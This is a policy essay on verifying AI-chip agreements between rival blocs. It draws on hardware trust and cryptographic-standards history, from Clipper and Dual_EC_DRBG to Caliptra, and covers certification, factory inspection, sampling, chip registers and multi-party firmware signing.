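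Engineers cannot prove that a secure enclosure will detect every attempt to break in. They can show that its mesh detected every drill and laser they tried, but a tool invented later might get past it. The tests may also destroy the sample, and the next enclosure off the production line may differ slightly. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest adapting existing designs for the logic and firmware, and developing new physical protection through close collaboration. But US export rules make the enclosure one of the hardest parts for American and Chinese engineers to discuss.

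The two processors would also need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, to protect the circuit that compares their results. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, China could make the enclosures for American chips and the United States those for Chinese chips, so that each had a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this swap to the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a way to restrict the rival's chips.

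### A secret cipher in the Clipper chip

Governments and companies have argued for decades about hidden flaws in security designs, and the Clipper chip is a clear case of secrecy destroying trust. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed the Clipper chip as an alternative, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). Blaze worked in AT&T's research laboratories at the time.

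The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip that April. The chip would encrypt calls with a strong cipher called Skipjack. Two government-approved databases would each hold half of the information needed to recover a chip's key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

The US government kept the Skipjack cipher secret because anyone who knew it could build a device that used it without giving the government a key, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The scheme therefore depended on hiding its design from the people it was supposed to reassure.

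Instead of publishing the Skipjack cipher, the government invited five outside experts to examine it. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break it. But the experts had only about five weeks and acknowledged that they could not match the scale of the NSA's own evaluation. They mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack, and ran some tests of their own with help from NSA staff.

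This did little to win over the public. Nearly all of the 298 comments that NIST received from industry organisations and individuals opposed the standard, but NIST approved it anyway. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had collected 225 of the comments, so they were not a random sample. Still, 15 of the 22 industry organisations objected to the secret cipher.

In 1994 Blaze found a weakness in a part of the system that Brickell and colleagues had left for a later report. A user could keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. AT&T was the only company to produce a full product, and the government eventually abandoned the scheme. It published the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998, and Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported findings the next day in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. Within a year, some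 of them had an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds.

No one broke the full cipher, so the five experts seem to have been right about it. But in 1993, outsiders had to take their word for it. A body governing AI chips should therefore require designs that stay secure when everything but the keys is published, and it should review the whole device before approving any part. If some details of an enclosure have to stay confidential, engineers from every member government should still see them.

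### Unexplained numbers in Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA later got a much more suspicious design, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, into a public standard. Computers turn the unpredictable numbers from such a generator into encryption keys, so anyone who can predict its output can defeat most of the encryption that relies on it.

The generator uses two fixed, public points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. At each step it multiplies both by a secret number *s*. It releases most of *sQ* as random output and uses *sP* to make the next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *d* and set *P* equal to *dQ*. That person could then guess the few missing digits of *sQ*, multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, and predict all later output.

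The NSA supplied *P* and *Q*. Researchers noticed the possible trapdoor in 2005, a year before NIST published the standard. In 2006, others showed that the output was not properly random. Discarding more of each output would have fixed that fault and closed the trapdoor. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

In September 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards, NIST told people to stop using the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator, and in 2015 it removed the generator from its standard. An outside review published by NIST (2014) explains how the generator got in. NIST had no experts in this kind of mathematics on its staff, so it relied on the NSA. Its staff asked whether they thought the algorithm had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. By then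 more than 50 certified security products contained the generator, although many may never have used it. Edward Felten, one of the reviewers, considered it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor.

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, points out that the points *P* and *Q* can be chosen in a way that proves nobody knows a trapdoor. The standard described a method for doing this, but it seems nobody used it. Products also had to include the NSA's original points to be certified.

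Felten proposed choosing such numbers at a public ceremony. In a chip body, each government could publish a digital fingerprint of a random number, and then all of them could reveal and combine their numbers. The fingerprints would prevent anyone from changing a number after seeing the others. It is not enough for one party to supply a random-looking starting value for a public formula, as the NSA did for another set of NIST standards. If one result in a million were secretly weak, the NSA could have tried about a million starting values until it found one that produced a weak result.

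Kelsey also blames poor records and a small editing group that dismissed outside criticism. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, an online history of the affair, found that none of the standards documents names an author for the generator. NIST now requires documents to list NSA co-authors as authors rather than in the acknowledgements. It also requires public analysis of any NSA-designed algorithm before considering it for a standard.

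Excluding intelligence agencies altogether would be a mistake, because they know a lot about attacks. Felten credits the NSA with strengthening parts of DES, an older encryption standard, although the agency also pushed for a shorter key that made DES easier to break. A chip body could accept help from the NSA or its Chinese counterparts if it published who proposed each component and who paid for the work, and if it had enough experts of its own to reject their advice.

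### Simon and Speck at ISO

Ashur and Luykx note in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in November 2005, even before NIST did. ISO's delegates therefore had their own reasons to be careful when the NSA returned with two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, meant for small devices with little computing power. The NSA published them in 2013, and the US delegation proposed them to ISO in 2014.

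ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* criticises the NSA for publishing the ciphers without the security analysis and design explanation that cryptographers normally expect. The NSA told the ISO working group that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. NIST had accepted the same kind of assurance for Dual_EC_DRBG.

Reuters reported in 2017 that the opponents included delegates from US allies, among them Germany, Japan and Israel, and that the NSA had dropped all but the strongest versions to win support. *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) reports that the NSA released a design rationale that year only after strong opposition, and that many questions remained open. Tech Monitor reports that one dispute concerned the matrices in the part of Simon that turns one key into many.

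ISO rejected both ciphers in April 2018, after considering them for about three and a half years. No one had published a successful attack on either full cipher, so the delegates may have turned down two sound designs. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium and campaigned against the ciphers, said that Russian and Chinese designers had been more cooperative about answering concerns. That is one opponent's view, but it suggests that both allies and rivals are more likely to trust a delegation that explains its work than one that refuses.

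A chip body should ask for the reasons behind each design submitted to it. It could require the designers to list the alternatives they considered, explain why they rejected them, and answer technical questions in writing by a deadline. Members could then reject an unexplained component without having to prove sabotage.

They would also have to stop a rejected component from returning through another committee. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018, seven months after the rejection, ISO published standards from a different committee for using both ciphers in radio identification tags. In a body governing chip verification, every committee that considers a component should receive any unanswered objections to it.

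### China and the Trusted Platform Module

China opposed the Trusted Platform Module even though its specification was public and its authors were known. Chinese rules restricted foreign encryption products, so computer makers often sold machines in China with the module disabled or missing. In 2007 the Chinese encryption regulator published the specification for China's own version, the Trusted Cryptography Module. China's opposition was partly industrial policy, because the rules gave Chinese security companies a protected market. But China also distrusted the module because American companies had chosen its ciphers, and better documentation would not have changed that.

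The next version of the international standard let manufacturers choose from several ciphers, including Chinese ones, and ISO adopted it in 2015 with China's support. Nationz, a Chinese company, makes modules for it. China could share the same interface without having to accept American encryption. A body governing AI chips could do the same by fixing what a report must contain and how others check it, while letting members choose some of the parts inside.

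Ciphers have to be chosen more carefully for a verification feature than for an office computer. An American inspector who receives a report signed with a Chinese method has to worry that China could forge the signature. A simple solution is for the processor to sign every report twice, once with a method the United States trusts and once with a method China trusts, so that a forger would have to defeat both methods. Double signing gives some of the benefit of redundant processors at little extra cost, although a single compromised processor could still sign the same false report twice.

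### What competitors have built together

Two open projects show that rival companies can at least agree on the logic of a security chip. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that measures a data-centre chip's firmware. OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip that protects a computer's keys and checks its firmware at startup.

| | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (2022) | Google, the British non-profit lowRISC and partners including ETH Zurich, Nuvoton and Western Digital (2019) |
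| Who decides | Engineers from participating companies, in a working group at the CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation | Committees of project partners, with lowRISC managing the work |
| Open | Specification, logic and firmware | Logic, firmware, tests and documentation |
| Proprietary | The rest of the host chip, its physical layout and the factory's systems for loading keys | The foundry's basic circuit designs, and some memory and sensor circuits |

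AMD and Nvidia compete in AI chips but share Caliptra, because customers gain little from each company inventing its own way to sign a firmware measurement. Caliptra's founders paid NCC Group, a British security company, to review the code, and published the findings in 2023. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, has manufactured OpenTitan chips. Both designs are licensed so that anyone, including Chinese companies, can study, copy and change them.

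Neither project has had to gain a hostile government's trust. Their founders are nearly all American or European, and they were developing a product rather than negotiating a treaty. Caliptra covers only a small part of an AI chip. A customer can read its published code, but cannot easily tell whether the Caliptra block inside a finished Nvidia chip matches that code, or what the closed circuits around the block do. Neither project includes the sort of enclosure that Aarne and Petrie want rivals to develop together.

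Open projects usually have few resources, but Aarne and Petrie note that governments and philanthropists could easily provide more. A chip body could pay for Chinese and American teams to review the same version of Caliptra and publish every flaw they found. The review would be a cheap first test of whether the two sides could work together, and it would be useful even if they never agreed on anything else.

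### The H20 dispute

Nvidia's dispute with Chinese regulators over its H20 chip is an example of an accusation with no agreed way to test it. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company said the US government would let it resume H20 sales to China. The regulator asked for documents about alleged backdoor risks, but its announcement contained no technical evidence.

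Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer post in which he also denied that they had kill switches or spyware. He described the Clipper chip as a lesson in why hardware should not contain such things. He was also addressing some people in Washington who wanted kill switches in exported chips.

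The denial did not restore sales. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia soon told some suppliers to stop work on it. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips. China also wanted to build up its own chip industry, so it is hard to say how much the backdoor allegation influenced these decisions.

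Chinese officials had some reason for suspicion, even without evidence against the H20. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate devices, placed in the packaging or the servers, so they are not evidence about Nvidia's chip design. But a government that reads about them will find it harder to believe that a published location feature is the only one.

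Nvidia could not have settled the matter with another statement, because only Nvidia could see the whole design. A chip body could require an accuser to identify the suspected feature, then let engineers from both sides examine the relevant code and test chips that they pick at random. The engineers would publish their findings, including any disagreements. This process would give regulators with real concerns better evidence and make it harder for others to sustain accusations that use security as a trade barrier.

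### Is every verification feature a backdoor?

Even a feature that passed such an examination would add code that may contain mistakes, and some critics would object that any circuit that reports on a chip gives outsiders something to exploit. But a verification feature does not need secrecy or remote control, whereas a backdoor normally works without the owner's knowledge or consent.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts the Clipper chip with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones. The Secure Enclave helps to block unauthorised software and protects the customer's data, while Clipper gave the government access to private calls. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, adds that advanced AI chips already have much of what verification needs. Data centres around the world already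 hold many chips with a protected key that signs reports, so if such a key counts as a backdoor, those chips have one too.

The owner's best protection is the ability to withhold a report. A guarantee processor could have no network connection of its own and hand each signed report to the owner, who would read it before deciding whether to send it. The owner's key should open even a log encrypted for inspectors. Others might draw conclusions from a missing report, but the owner would not have given up any data or control of the chip. The owner would not have time to read replies to timed location checks before they were sent, because they have to leave within milliseconds, but could still record every reply and switch the service off.

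A processor could be designed to leak secrets through its signatures, because many signing methods include random-looking numbers that can hide a message. Engineers can prevent this with a method that allows only one valid signature for each report.

The owner's right to inspect the feature is less reassuring, because much of an AI chip is closed, most buyers have no laboratory that could examine it, and a firmware update can change the feature after it has been inspected. The right to refuse the feature can also become meaningless if a company that refuses cannot buy more chips. In 2025 Reber distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's monitoring tool is public and runs as ordinary software, but Nvidia plans to make it compulsory for foreign cloud companies, which is hard to reconcile with the word "optional".

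The backdoor objection is much stronger against chips that block forbidden work, because their owners cannot opt out once the rules are in force. A government might still accept this outside control if it had agreed to the rules and had a say in changing them. The standard for a verification feature could prevent such control by forbidding any outside command that slows or stops the chip. Chinese engineers could watch a chip's network traffic to see whether it sent reports on its own, but they would need the firmware's source code to look for a hidden stop command.

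## Certifying chips and overseeing their production

Chinese engineers might read all of a processor's firmware and find no hidden stop command, but still not know whether the chips in their data centres match the design they studied. Conformity assessment, which means testing and certifying a product against a specification, has to establish whether they do. Certifying a prototype would not be enough, because someone could alter the design at the factory, swap devices during shipment or tamper with them years after installation.

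Aarne and Petrie describe most of the checks a device would need on its way to a data centre. The table shows who would carry out each of those checks under a body with two rival blocs. The rules on payment and disclosure are suggestions based on how existing schemes work.

| Step | Who checks | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory evaluation of a prototype | One laboratory from each bloc | The maker, through the body | The public sees a summary, and member governments' engineers see the full report |
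| Factory oversight | Resident inspectors from each bloc | All members, through dues | The body, which tells every government about a breach |
| Basic test of every guarantee processor | A laboratory independent of the factory | The maker, through a fee per chip | The body and the maker |
| Close examination of a random sample | Laboratories from both blocs | The maker, through the same fee | All member governments |
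| Secure shipment | The receiving data centre, with spot checks by inspectors | The buyer | The body, the maker and the buyer |
| Registration | The body, which audits what owners report | All members, through dues | The owner's government and the body |
| Later inspection | Inspectors from both blocs | All members, through dues | The inspected state first, then all member governments |

Chip makers would pay the body, which would choose the laboratory, because a laboratory that depends on a chip maker for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

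### Which states accept a certificate

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement is the nearest thing to an international system for certifying secure hardware. Common Criteria is a shared method for evaluating the security of IT products. A company states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory tests the claim, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The company normally pays the laboratory. The public can read the claim and a summary report, but the detailed findings stay confidential.

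The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Half issue or authorise certificates, and the rest only accept them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists the United States, Japan, South Korea and India among the issuing states. Neither China nor Taiwan is a member.

Under Common Criteria's *Management Committee Operating Procedures* (2004), a state that wants to issue certificates must first let experienced certifiers from other members study its rules and then visit for two weeks. The certifiers follow at least two real certifications, and later teams check that standards have not slipped. American and Chinese certifiers could observe each other in the same way, at least for the parts of a chip's design that export law lets them discuss.

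However, mutual recognition is limited to fairly low assurance levels. Common Criteria has seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and ISO describes the lowest two as "functionally tested" and "structurally tested". Members fully recognise certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that members have agreed for that type of product. Without such a profile, other members treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as an EAL2 certificate, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

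Writing a profile for guarantee processors would raise the limit on mutual recognition to EAL4 but no further. Even EAL4 assumes an attacker with modest skill and equipment, and a guarantee processor would have to resist a state. Members would therefore stop recognising one another's certificates at about the level of security an AI agreement would begin to require. A smaller group of European governments, called SOG-IS, accepted one another's smartcard certificates at the highest levels, presumably because a few friendly governments could examine one another's laboratories closely. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* lists SOG-IS as a separate arrangement.

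Even friendly governments are reluctant to rely on private certifiers. The EU replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, and its national certification bodies had to stop issuing certificates after 27 February 2026. Private companies now issue them. *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, explains that such a company needs a government licence before other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) will recognise its certificates. A government body must also approve each certificate.

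Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 because few British companies wanted them and its cybersecurity agency thought that testing single products was becoming less relevant. Certificates stay on the main list for five years, but each applies to a particular version of a product, so a firmware update can make a certificate out of date much sooner.

### Reviewing every firmware version

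The Open Compute Project, through which large data-centre companies share hardware designs, has a review programme that handles updates better. Its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (SAFE, 2023) requires a review of every production version of the firmware. Cloud companies had been paying for separate audits of the same devices, and SAFE also lets them share one review.

The device maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list and agrees on the scope of the review. The narrowest scope covers the code and architecture, a wider one adds the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of the device, and the widest adds resistance to physical attack. The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes. The maker receives a detailed confidential report, and the public can receive a short one that lists the remaining vulnerabilities.

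*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that a SAFE review does not give a pass or fail result. The maker decides whether to publish the short report, but must publish it to claim the programme's endorsement. If a device has no published report, a buyer cannot tell whether it had a bad review or none. A newer set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., partly addresses this problem. A reviewer can test a device against S.O.L.I.D. and report whether it complies, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

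The short report is the part most worth copying. The reviewer signs it and includes a digital fingerprint of the exact firmware reviewed. A verifier could compare that fingerprint with the measurement in a chip's attestation to check automatically whether anyone had reviewed that version, a use Common Criteria certificates were not designed for.

SAFE reviewers work mainly by reading code, and they do not watch the factory or check that the chips it ships match the design they reviewed. The programme also draws on a small pool of experts. NCC Group helped write its testing methods and later reviewed Caliptra under SAFE. This overlap is understandable in a new field, but a body certifying chips for rival states would want to separate the people who write the tests from those who sell testing.

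### When the evaluator answers to an adversary

Both programmes depend on trust in the evaluator, which rival governments would lack. The NSA runs the US body that oversees Common Criteria certificates. Canada's belongs to its signals intelligence agency and Spain's to its national intelligence service. A Chinese official would learn little from a certificate that the NSA had approved. China tests products against its own version of the same criteria, but researchers have linked its main evaluation centre to the Ministry of State Security, so an American official would learn little from a Chinese certificate either.

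SAFE's private reviewers are more independent of governments. The programme bars reviewers that are controlled by the company they audit or affiliated with a firm that sells vulnerabilities, and it can suspend a reviewer over doubts about its "allegiances". But a government might still legally compel a reviewer in its country to stay silent about a flaw.

Britain tried another approach with Huawei. From 2010, the company paid for an evaluation centre in England whose staff held British security clearances. A senior British intelligence official later chaired the board that oversaw the centre. The staff could read code that most Huawei customers never saw. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. In 2020, after new US sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, the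 government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

The British centre shows that a suspected company can pay for a hostile examination without controlling it. A body with two blocs could require each to examine the other's devices, so that no device qualified without a certificate from both. A laboratory that hid a flaw would then risk the other side finding it. The second evaluation would roughly double the cost. It would also give both intelligence services a chance to find flaws and keep them secret, so laboratories should have to submit their findings to both blocs at the same time.

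A neutral evaluator would be cheaper. Baker and colleagues expect states to worry less that it will steal secrets or sabotage equipment, but note that it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A neutral laboratory could also settle disagreements between the two blocs' laboratories.

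### Inspectors in the factory

Laboratories would test the prototype, but confirming that a plant's chips matched it would require people and cameras inside the plant. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the international body, the main member states, or both could watch every plant involved. Each major bloc would have one representative on site at all times. The plant would strictly control access and check its staff for links to intelligence agencies. Its machines might also be locked to the approved design unless the international body gave permission to make something else.

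Joint staffing works because the inspectors distrust each other. If an American inspector ignored an unexplained change to the production line, a Chinese inspector would have a strong reason to report it. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so two blocs that each kept one inspector on duty at each of ten sites would need about 100 inspectors. If each inspector cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $25 million a year, or $25 per chip if the sites produced a million chips a year. Based on these rough figures, inspectors' wages would probably not be the main obstacle.

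Access would be a bigger problem, because the Taiwanese government would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials work inside TSMC's plants. The members could avoid part of the dispute by making the guarantee processor separately, with an older production process in a country both blocs accepted. The processor is small and may not need TSMC's latest technology, although it would have to be fast enough to monitor the AI chip's traffic. Inspectors would still need some access to the places where workers joined the two chips and closed the secure enclosure.

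A laboratory not run by the manufacturer would then put every guarantee processor through automated tests. If the factory knew which laboratory would receive which chips, it could send the bad ones to a friendly laboratory. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose assigning the chips from each production line to laboratories at random. Neither the factory nor any single government should control the draw. After the factory had listed the finished devices by serial number, both blocs could run the draw together in a ceremony like the one Felten proposed.

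Hardware makers would worry about what these visitors might learn. Cameras could cover doors, people and sealed containers without showing the settings on the machines. Laboratories could compare a chip with its design inside a controlled room and release only the locations of any differences. Baker and colleagues note that much leading AI chip technology has reportedly been stolen already, which may reduce the harm from further disclosure. This argument is unlikely to persuade Nvidia to disclose the rest.

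The two groups of researchers differ on how open the oversight should be. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details confidential so that cheaters cannot prepare for every check. Aarne and Petrie would publish the procedures and pay people to find weaknesses, including intelligence agencies authorized to try to compromise production. They argue that secrecy would achieve little because the most likely attackers are member states, which would know the procedures anyway. Their argument is convincing for the procedures, but the results of each random draw should stay secret until inspectors need them.

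### How many devices to examine

Automated tests can find a chip that does not work, but they may miss one that works normally but contains something extra. Aarne and Petrie therefore want laboratories to examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. The laboratories would feed each device unusual inputs, check that its self-disablement mechanism responds to tampering, and image some of the chips in detail.

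If a production run contains *n* faulty devices and the body samples at rate *p*, each faulty device escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a sampling rate of one in 1,000 and 1,000 faulty devices, that chance is 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the right figure in a footnote, but they mislabel the formula as the chance that no faulty device is sampled, which is 37 per cent.

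The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every faulty device it receives. The table compares that with two less favourable cases.

| Faulty devices in the run | Laboratory recognises all of them | Laboratory recognises a random half | All share one fault, with a 50% chance that the laboratory's tests can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 48% |

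If two laboratories shared the samples at random and one was corrupt and always covered up faults, only half of the faulty samples would reach the honest laboratory. The effective sampling rate would fall to one in 2,000, and the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 faulty devices would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. The body could make up for this by doubling the sample.

A larger sample would help much less if every chip had the same fault. The tests would either detect it in all of them or miss it in all of them, so the chance of catching it could never exceed 50 per cent. This case is more realistic, because a saboteur who altered a whole production run would probably make the same change in every chip. Using two laboratories with different equipment would then be better than sending more chips to one.

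In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well these examinations work by comparing microscope images of four chips with their design files. One team had introduced ten small differences between each chip and its file, and a second team had to find them. The second team found 37 of the 40, including all 30 on the three older chips. On the newest chip, whose production process dates from around 2011, it missed three of the six differences in which one circuit element replaced another, and it raised 360 false alarms.

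Imaging slightly less than one square millimetre of the newest chip took about 36 hours. An Nvidia H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that pace would need about three and a half years, and the H100's features are much finer. A guarantee processor of five square millimetres would take about eight days, which is another reason to make it separately on an older process. Baker and colleagues propose speeding up the work by using many microscopes, examining different layers on different copies of the chip, and imaging only the parts that matter for security.

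False alarms would also expose some of the maker's secrets, because someone would have to look closely at each suspicious area. Puschner and colleagues blame dust and debris for some of the false alarms and expect better images and software to improve the results. Their method also relies on the design file being trustworthy. If a rival designed the chip, reviewers would have to check the file itself for backdoors.

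Imaging destroys the chip. If each chip costs $30,000, examining one in 1,000 from a run of a million would cost $30 million in lost chips, or $30 for each chip made. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one faulty device when the run contains only 100, the body would have to examine about 3 per cent of the run, at a cost of roughly $900 million. It could save most of that by sampling guarantee processors and enclosures before anyone attached them to AI chips, then examining fewer finished devices.

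The right sampling rate depends on which violation members fear. By examining one chip in 1,000, they would almost certainly detect an attempt to secretly train a large model with 30,000 faulty chips, provided that examiners could recognise the fault. But Aarne and Petrie point out that someone might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model from the system. The same sample would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including that device, so members would have to rely on the enclosure and on later inspections.

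### From the factory to the data centre

A device that passed all these checks could still go missing or be altered on its way to the customer. Aarne and Petrie call for shipping devices between sites in highly secure, tamper-evident packaging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds video surveillance in storage and during transport. The maker could also lock a server so that it starts only after the customer enters a secret shared with the maker, a method Ruiloba Portilla describes in a survey of security standards. This would protect the customer from thieves and impostors, but not from a dishonest maker.

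Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer as random a mixture of devices as possible. An American maker could then not reserve a special batch for China, and a buyer that had bribed someone in the factory could not count on receiving the altered chips. Random allocation would have to happen before companies such as Dell or Lenovo built the chips into servers, and it would complicate deliveries for customers who expected complete systems on a fixed date.

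Shipments are hard to follow because some customers buy from Nvidia and others from server builders, distributors or resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that nobody could trace the full paper trail of every chip. It proposes tracing a random sample from the manufacturer to the final data centre through contracts, transport logs and delivery records, as certification schemes do for sustainable commodities. The company's own compliance staff, accredited auditors or the US Commerce Department could do the tracing. In an agreement between rivals, only auditors accepted by both sides would be suitable.

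*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner of a missing chip responsible for it. This would give distributors a good reason to check buyers and report sales promptly. The rule would work best against companies with a business to protect, because a shell company can close before anyone asks it for the chips.

### What goes on the register

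Those ownership records would form the register. Ansari describes one that follows each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction and compares it to the accounting of nuclear material. Inspectors would use it to choose which chips to examine, and governments would use it to identify whom to hold responsible for a violation and to help them notice if someone was gathering older chips into a large cluster. Aarne and Petrie propose registering five kinds of entity and making all of them subject to random inspections.

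| Entity | Who could register it | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip with a guarantee processor | Its owner | The owner still controls it and nobody has tampered with it |
| AI chip without a guarantee processor | Its owner | The owner still controls it and it is not part of a powerful unregistered cluster |
| Data centre | Its operator | It contains no unregistered AI clusters |
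| Chip factory | The foundry | Its production lines are not making unregistered AI chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | The equipment maker and the foundry | It is at the registered factory, on the registered production line |

Oversight would be easiest to start at the factories because there are so few. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points to advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI chip to its memory, where TSMC has no rival of comparable scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also monitor the plants that make memory and processors, test chips and assemble servers. As a fallback, *How to Catch a GPU* would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track, and the draft agreement considers banning all new AI chips if monitoring proved impossible. Members that had joined mainly to prove their own compliance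 would be unlikely to accept either measure.

Existing chips would be harder to register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions, and there are more now. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' sales records and any government registers. It would probably find most chips in large data centres but be less reliable for chips that had passed through several resellers. Owners would also have to send failed chips to a trusted site for destruction, since otherwise someone could report a working chip as scrap and keep it.

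A complete register would show where every member's computing power is, and governments would hesitate to give it to an international body that spies might infiltrate. Each government could instead keep its own entries and give the body a digital fingerprint of each one. When inspectors selected an entry, the government would reveal it, and the inspectors would use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed it. The body would still need the total number of chips at each site to plan its visits.

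*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes that inspectors visit at short notice, select a random sample of chips by their identifiers and examine them for tampering. If the owner had tampered with 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre, examining 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, provided the signs were visible. The same sample would be enough whether the data centre held 20,000 chips or 200,000. If the owner had tampered with only one chip in 1,000, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. Tamper-resistant cameras could watch the racks between visits, as long as they revealed nothing about the work in progress.

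Random inspections of registered data centres would miss unregistered ones. To find those, inspectors would have to rely on satellite images, tips from employees and national intelligence agencies, which have sometimes led the International Atomic Energy Agency to undeclared nuclear sites. Inspectors would also need the right to visit places that are not on the register. A government requesting such a visit should have to give the body some evidence, because otherwise it could use inspections to look around a rival's military bases.

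## Controlling keys, rule updates and the power to disable chips

A firmware update can change how a chip behaves even after the chip has passed every inspection. The firmware determines what the guarantee processor counts, what it reports and, in a ruleset-based agreement, which computations it blocks. Anyone who can sign an update that the chips accept can therefore change the behaviour of millions of installed chips without entering a data centre.

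This makes control of the signing keys more important than votes on the specification. A government that loses a vote can appeal, delay or keep a different standard in its own market, as China did with Wi-Fi encryption, but a signed update changes the chips themselves. If one company held the only signing key, as Nvidia does today for its own chips, it could refuse to carry out a rule that the members had approved or issue one that nobody had voted for. The members' decisions would take effect on the chips only if the chips checked for the right signatures.

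### How chips check several signatures

A phone normally accepts an update if the maker has signed it. Petrie and Aarne adapt this method so that a guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* parties have signed it, which is called a k-of-n rule. The processor stores all *n* parties' public keys. It computes a digital fingerprint of the new firmware, checks each signature against it, and accepts the update once it finds valid signatures from *k* different parties whose keys it stores.

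The signers never have to combine their private keys, so each government can create and guard its own in its own country. The chips could also require more signatures for bigger changes. Replacing all the firmware might need a supermajority, while adjusting a training limit within an agreed range might need only a simple majority.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, chips would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. The approvers would be a few major states or groups of states, and the factory would load their public keys onto the chips during assembly. Smaller states could share one key, but they would need their own voting rule for using it.

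Requiring every approver to sign a rule update protects each one from rules aimed at it. But it also lets the approver least worried about AI set the limits, because nobody can tighten them without that approver's consent. Adding approvers slows agreement and probably loosens the rules.

If an approver lost the only copy of its key, for example in a fire, the chips could never accept new rules again. The other approvers could have the power to replace a lost key, but they might then expel a member by falsely claiming that its key was lost. It would be safer for each approver to register a spare public key in advance and store the matching private key somewhere else.

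### When the rules expire

An owner could avoid a new restriction by never installing the update that contains it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have each update expire, perhaps after one month while the firmware is new and after three months once it is stable. A clock inside the device tracks the time, and if the owner has not installed a newer update by the deadline, the chip locks or permits only a smaller set of computations. Owners can transfer updates to the chips by any route, so the chips do not need an internet connection.

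Expiry creates a different danger, because every chip would lock if the approvers could not agree on the next update. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller share of the approvers keep the current rules in force for longer.

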